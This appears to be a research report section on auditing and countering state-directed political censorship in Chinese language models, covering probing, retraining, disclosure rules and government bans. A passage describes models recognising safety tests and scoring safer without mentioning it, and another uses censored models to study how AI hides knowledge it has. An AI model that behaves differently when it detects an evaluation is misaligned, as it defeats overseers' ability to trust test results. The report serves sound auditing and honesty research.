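Researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They often use a probe, a simple program that learns to sort prompts into categories from those numbers. Frank's probes separated politically sensitive prompts from harmless ones with 100% accuracy in all nine models he tested, but that accuracy alone does not show that each model contained a detector for forbidden politics.

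But the same kind of probe also separated questions about food from questions about technology with 100% accuracy. In Qwen3-8B it even succeeded when Frank shuffled the political labels at random. He had only 48 prompts, and the model represented each one with 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers, a probe can always find a combination that fits 48 labels, even if the labels are random.

A better test uses subjects that the probe has not seen. Frank trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth, where they were right 92% to 100% of the time. A similar test with shuffled labels gave results close to 50%. The models therefore represent political sensitivity as a general idea, but this doesn't show that anyone tuned them to censor it. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 98%, and Yi, a Chinese model with a detectable political signal, never refused a political question in English.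 A model may need to recognise that a subject is sensitive simply to discuss it well.

Researchers can test whether the signal affects the answers by suppressing it. When Frank did this in four models, refusals disappeared, while suppressing unrelated signals, such as the formality of the text, had little effect. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it links the signal to the model's behaviour.

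The content of the answers improved less. Across three of the models, fully accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began to invent things, and 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank infers that the intervention damaged the model's knowledge of the subject as well as its tendency to censor it. An auditor who saw only those answers might wrongly conclude that Qwen had never learned about Tiananmen.

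These methods require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on most commercial chatbots. Results from one model also may not apply to another. When Frank transferred the political signal he had found in Qwen3-8B to GLM-4-9B, it had no clear effect on refusals.

### Censored models as a test of honesty

Researchers who develop lie detectors for AI need models that give false answers despite having learned the correct ones. They usually train a model to hide specific information, but information hidden artificially may be unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses Chinese models instead, because they already withhold some of the information they have learned.

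The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999. They kept the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and set aside 10 for development, leaving 90 for the test. To build an answer key, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and had Gemini check them. The finished key contained more than 1,500 facts.

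Several general methods of encouraging honesty brought out facts that the models usually withheld. Across ten attempts at each question, a smaller Qwen3 model normally revealed 26% of the facts. This rose to 73% after training on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics. Those examples could not have taught the model the facts, so it must have learned them earlier. No method removed every falsehood, and some may have worked by disrupting the tendency to withhold facts. Training on ordinary chat conversations, for example, also made the answers more truthful.

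The models were also good at recognising their own false answers. When the researchers presented a model with one of its earlier answers as another model's work, it judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking a model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller Qwen3 model reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

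These results are strong evidence that ignorance does not explain many of the falsehoods. They are weaker evidence of state-directed tuning, because a model trained on both official and independent accounts may repeat the official one only because it was more common in the training data. The lie-detection test also used only clearly true and clearly false answers, whereas a reframed answer may contain no false statement to detect.

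### Searching for topics nobody listed

A fixed list of questions can find only the censorship its writers expected. Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for forbidden subjects. It gets a model to name sensitive subjects, checks separately whether the model refuses requests about them, and uses each discovery to look for others.

The program was first tested on Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data covers 36 topics or kinds of request that it should refuse. The program found more than 80% of them within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model directly to list its forbidden topics found 77% and took fewer prompts, so the program had only a small advantage. It was more useful with the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, where it found subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed.

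Rager and colleagues also examined a version of the same model that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Perplexity had tested it with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The automated search also found little in the full version, but a compressed copy, which needs less memory, still gave refusals that matched the party's position. People who run models on their own hardware often use compressed copies, so an audit of the full version may not cover what they use.

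The program searches for refusals, so it would miss subjects on which the model fluently repeats the official account. Finding those subjects automatically is harder because it requires a standard for what a complete and accurate answer would contain.

### Facts that nobody outside can check

Some subjects have no reliable answer key. The key for the honesty test consists of facts that two American models accept. If censors removed every report of a local protest before anyone outside China copied it, the protest would be missing from those models' training data too. A Chinese model's denial would then look accurate.

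Repeating the question exposed Qwen's false answer about Qin Gang, but it is less conclusive here. If a date and place appear in only one attempt, the model may have invented them, so the auditor would need a local witness, a photograph or an official document before calling the denial false.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not answer as it would in ordinary use, a problem that Ozerov met with yes-or-no questions. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, used fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or continued operation to measure how well models recognise tests. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at almost 80%.

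*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models' scores had risen from near zero in a few months. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, warned that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model once it gets deployed". None of the scenarios concerned politics, though, so the scores do not show that political audits are wrong.

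Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that this recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that explicit thoughts about being tested had little effect on benchmark answers. It also cites an experiment in which such thoughts made models less likely to act covertly. In another, models that had learned how evaluations are designed scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" is not enough to detect this effect.

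A model might give a more critical answer when a question seems to come from a Western researcher and a more loyal one when it seems to come from a regulator, so it is hard to predict which way a political audit would be distorted. Auditors can reduce the problem by putting the subject inside an ordinary task, such as a request for help with a school essay, and checking whether the answer changes.

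### Closed services

Outsiders can't inspect the weights, hidden instructions or filters of a closed service, and the company can change any of them during an audit. An auditor abroad may also be unable to test the service that people in China use. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese chatbots commonly require a phone number to open an account, and that some accept only mainland numbers, which are tied to identity documents.

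A refusal on DeepSeek's website looks much the same whether it comes from the model or from a filter, and Ablove and colleagues needed decrypted traffic to tell the two apart. Running an open-weight model privately removes the website's filters, so any refusal comes from the model. Testing both the downloaded model and the live service therefore shows more than testing either alone.

A private copy can also give bad results if the auditor sets it up incorrectly. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it ran the model on rented hardware with the developer's recommended settings. It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores on a science benchmark to rule out set-up errors.

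Technical errors on a live service may also be a sign of censorship. Frank had to exclude eight of his 46 models because they returned too many errors, and he suspects that extra filtering caused some of the Qwen errors. An auditor who discards every error as missing data could lose the most heavily censored answers. Auditors can check for this by asking harmless questions at the same time and seeing whether they fail as often.

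### No agreed neutral point

A comparison can show that a model treats two governments differently, but not which answer is fair. Using an American model as the standard doesn't solve this, because a model can do well on its developer's test of balance and still fail someone else's. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026), but Claude shares the slant that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese-language answers.

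An auditor can report the difference between two sets of answers, as with Qwen3's unequal treatment of China and Belgium, instead of a distance from some neutral point. For instance, a model might mention civilian deaths in nine out of ten answers about Kent State but in two out of ten about Tiananmen. If the auditor also publishes the questions, full answers and scoring rules, anyone who objects to the scoring can redo it.

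## Ways to resist state-directed tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to change its answers, for example by retraining it. People without the weights are limited to finding out where the model came from, declining to buy it, or checking its answers against another source. Retraining has the most evidence behind it, but so far it has only partly worked.

### Retraining an open-weight model

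The best-known attempt is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. In a blog post quoted by eWeek, Perplexity's staff wrote that they could not make use of R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". They gave the model further post-training and tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. According to Perplexity's description of the model, *R1 1776*, the retrained model matched the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

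Perplexity ran those tests itself, and they measured only evasion. Rager and colleagues found that compressing a smaller version of R1 1776 brought back some refusals. The largest version has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so people running the model at home need a smaller or compressed copy.

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for a wider test, *Guided Intelligence*, published in February 2026, in which the China Media Project questioned models linked to ten companies. Some were original Chinese models and others were derived models, which a second developer makes by training an existing model further. None was completely free of what the Communist Party calls public opinion guidance, which includes omission and reframing as well as refusals. Even versions of DeepSeek that developers had released as "uncensored" leaned towards the official account.

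Abeja, a Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia, built one derived model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When the testers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one attempt it said that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". When asked about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, it acknowledged Japan's control. When the testers added the islands' Chinese name, Diaoyu, to the question, it claimed that they had been Chinese since ancient times.

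A typing error could have the same effect. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on DeepSeek's V3, gave a balanced answer in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the testers changed "its" to "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. The retraining had apparently not covered the misspelling, and a developer who tests only correctly written questions would miss the problem.

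The China Media Project chose its examples to show how guidance works, and it published few rates. A single slanted answer means a model isn't "completely free" of guidance, so the result doesn't show how much the retraining had achieved. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put 300 questions in Chinese to 25 open-weight models, including four that Japanese companies had derived from Qwen. The questions come from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to accompany the official safety requirements. Ito and Takaguchi searched for set phrases to count the answers that refused or that hedged with words such as "As an AI language model".

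| Models | Share of answers that refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| Nine Qwen models | 54% on average, from 30% to 67% |
| Four Japanese models derived from Qwen | 0%, 0%, 11% and 36% |
| Four Llama models from Meta | 0%, 0.3%, 1.3% and 21% |

All four derived models refused less often than the average Qwen model, and two never refused. Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why those two did better, because all four had received further training on Japanese text.

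The phrase search probably makes the derived models look more independent than they are. One of them called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and another condemned the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent. At least in translation, neither reply contains a phrase the search would have caught. But Ito and Takaguchi also read the answers and confirmed that much of the political tuning was gone from the two best models. Their questions never mention Tiananmen or Xi Jinping by name. Some ask for help spreading false information, which a careful model from any country might refuse.

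### What retraining costs

Removing a model's refusals seems to be fairly cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China estimated that stripping the safeguards from a powerful new Chinese open-weight model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They meant this as a warning, since the same access that lets developers remove political censorship also lets them remove protections against cyberattacks.

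Teaching a model to answer accurately costs more than suppressing its refusals. Frank found that suppressing refusals hardly increased the number of fully accurate answers. *Guided Intelligence* adds that thorough retraining takes time, money and a knowledge of China that most developers don't have. A company that makes an assistant for factory workers has little reason to pay for a better account of Tibetan history. The China Media Project suggests that European developers use the EU's AI Factories, which offer free computing, to retrain Chinese models and share the results. This would spread the cost, but someone would still have to decide what the new answers should be.

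A developer can avoid some of the work by starting from an earlier model. The China Media Project found almost no guidance in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but some of the strongest in a later version of R1. Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, while its successor, Qwen3, refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. However, older models also have drawbacks. Qwen2.5 was much easier than Qwen3 to trick into giving dangerous information.

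Connecting a model to outside sources may also help. Without internet access, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking repeated official positions on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on both and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. Moonshot had also trained that version further, so web search may not explain the whole difference. But when asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the online version put the same study tour first in all six attempts, and that tour was partly run by a university that has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on publicity for foreigners.

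### Documenting and balancing the training text

Developers who build a model from scratch can address slant in the training data before it affects the model. They can publish how much of their text in each language comes from state media, independent news, reference works and other sources. If one source dominates, they can use less of it or add more of the others.

Removing known government sites from training data is the easiest step, but it would miss the many copies of state articles on other sites. Searching for copied wording would find more, though it requires a collection of state articles in every language. TildeOpen's developers removed Russian state propaganda because they were looking for it, and few developers will do the same for 40 languages.

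Adding independent text is practical in Chinese, which has a large press outside the mainland, but much harder in Turkmen. Such text could also help with retraining. Ito and Takaguchi describe Wikipedia as part of the usual Japanese mix for further training and note that China's 2024 safety requirements kept it out of the training data.

The evidence for balancing is indirect, because Waight and colleagues trained a model on state articles but didn't test whether adding independent ones would reverse the effect. Heavy filtering would also remove useful facts, since state newspapers report floods, football results and new railway lines. Companies have a reason to document few of their sources, because a full list would help competitors and might invite copyright claims.

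### Disclosure of origin and test results

A buyer can't account for a model's tuning without knowing which model is inside the product. *Guided Intelligence* describes a gap in the EU's AI Act, as it stood in early 2026, that could keep this information from Europeans. A developer outside the EU could make a few changes to a DeepSeek model, rename it and post it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. DeepSeek's licence wouldn't require the developer to disclose the model's origin. If a company in Lyon then used the renamed model in a public chatbot, the chatbot would have to tell people that they were talking to an AI, but not which one.

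The Act could also discourage companies from removing Chinese tuning. The company in Lyon has fairly light duties as a "deployer", which only uses somebody else's model. If it substantially retrained the model, it would become a "provider", with more paperwork and higher costs. The China Media Project wants to require anyone who builds or deploys an AI product to prominently disclose the underlying model, and argues that this would add no financial or bureaucratic burden. That is plausible for a product built directly on one model, but less so for a company at the end of a chain of renamed models, which may not know what the original model was.

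American officials have considered a similar rule for a different purpose. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), three people told Reuters about a plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, existing federal guidance on "woke AI" requires contractors to explain how a model was trained or modified but exempts open-source models. The exemption is large because most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

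Buyers would learn fairly little about a model's slant from a label of origin. R1-Zero and the later R1 differ in slant though both come from DeepSeek, and some South Korean and French models have repeated Beijing's positions. Buyers would learn more if sellers published the results of a political test in each language the buyers plan to use and named the exact version tested. Sellers would have to repeat the test after every update, and those who wrote their own questions could easily pass, as companies in China can under the national standard. A common set of questions, some of them changed each time, would be harder to prepare for.

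### Bans in government purchasing

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the two House committees recommended going further in 12 proposals, some of which Smalley (2026) lists in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose a list of the AI components in each product, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives.

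A ban is simple and doesn't depend on finding every slanted answer. Senator Tom Cotton called for a similar ban for agencies and contractors. In a letter reported in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he argued that auditing open-weight models "produces limited assurances". A federal agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public can also reasonably insist on one that doesn't describe Taiwan as a Chinese province.

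The committees were mainly worried about other risks, though, such as cyberattacks, dependence on Chinese suppliers and the copying of American models. A ban is a poor remedy for political tuning because a contractor that uses Qwen only to sort invoices would still have to pay for a replacement. The House Homeland Security Committee accepts that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

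Enforcement would also be difficult. The committees themselves warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Most of the burden would fall on honest contractors, while a renamed model might go unnoticed. Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 sometimes repeats the party line but would presumably pass because it is American. R1 1776 might fail because of its Chinese origin, however well Perplexity had retrained it. Developers would then have less reason to retrain such models.

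Some of these drawbacks depend on how Congress writes the rule. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from 2025, would have let agencies use a banned model with prior approval, according to MeriTalk. Congress could also make the alternatives more attractive. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Under either approach, Americans could still use DeepSeek privately to ask about politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet.

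### What users can do

Users outside China can ask models from different countries the same question, or ask one model in two languages. This costs almost nothing and needs no technical skill. The better answer is sometimes in a language other than English. In the China Media Project's tests, Qwen3's English output aggressively defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang, but its Thai and Hindi output cited criticism from Amnesty International.

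A user who asks two models the same question and gets conflicting answers knows to look further. Matching answers may still leave out the same fact, so it helps to ask for names, dates and sources that the user can check elsewhere. The main obstacle is that people seldom check an answer that looks complete. Someone who already suspects a slant will compare models, but a student asking about an unfamiliar event for a school essay probably won't.

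People in China can compare domestic chatbots without any special software. Companies set different limits, so one chatbot may answer a question that another refuses. Asking the same chatbot several times can also produce a franker reply, as with Qwen's answers about Qin Gang. But none of them is likely to give a full account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

Most people need a VPN to reach a foreign model. Students, researchers and people who work with foreign companies are the most likely to have one. Those who read English can also avoid some of the slant in American models' Chinese answers. The experiment with students in Beijing suggests that many others wouldn't bother to use foreign models even if access were free.

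The risk depends on who the user is and which tool they use. Ordinary users seldom face punishment for getting round the firewall, although police have fined some people for using unauthorised VPNs. Activists and Uyghurs face a much greater risk for doing the same. Questions to a domestic chatbot leave a record, often under an account tied to an identity document, and the provider must report illegal use. Running an open-weight model on a private computer avoids sending the company such a record, but the model keeps its tuning, and the user needs suitable hardware and some skill.

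### Does counter-tuning replace one official line with another?

Some people object that retraining a Chinese model only gives it a different government's opinions. On the Hugging Face page for Perplexity's retrained model, R1 1776, commenters accused the company of adding biased content about China, and one said it had "dumped anti-China political materials" into the model. Perplexity also weakened its claim that the model is unbiased by naming it after the year of American independence.

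Perplexity's tests can't show whether R1 1776 was fair. They penalised evasive and sanitised answers but didn't check for false or one-sided criticism, so a model that exaggerated every accusation against Beijing could have scored very well.

The objection is right about some derived models. The China Media Project reports that chatbots built on DeepSeek by Indian companies refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. It also asked a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5 about abuses in prisons the UAE ran in Yemen. The model gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and repeated the government's denial. In both cases, developers had adapted a Chinese model for a new audience, and the resulting models protected the Indian and Emirati governments.

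Restoring a missing fact is different from adding an opinion. Retraining a model to state that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in 1989 doesn't take Washington's side, but retraining it to call China's political system illegitimate does at least take a side. Many answers fall between these two, and Ito and Takaguchi ask how to measure the boundaries between Chinese, Western and Japanese norms. Their results show the difficulty. One of Meta's Llama 2 models refused more than a fifth of the questions, without any instruction from Chinese officials. For example, it declined a request to attack the Communist Party's historical image.

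Having many models to choose from helps users avoid depending on one political line, but only if they can access other models and think to compare their answers. Otherwise each country may end up with a chatbot biased toward its own government. NurAI already gives different answers about who owns an area claimed by China, Malaysia and Indonesia, depending on the language of the question.

When a developer publishes its rules, outsiders can see what it was trying to do, but the rules may still be unfair, as China's published national standard shows. A developer that retrains a model should also publish the training examples, because it can promise to be factual and still choose facts very selectively.

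Outside audits are the best answer to the objection, provided they hold the retrainer's own government to the same standard. An auditor of R1 1776 could ask about both the Vietnamese villagers American soldiers killed at My Lai in 1968 and the civilians Chinese soldiers killed in Beijing, then check whether the model gives the death toll and names those responsible in each case.
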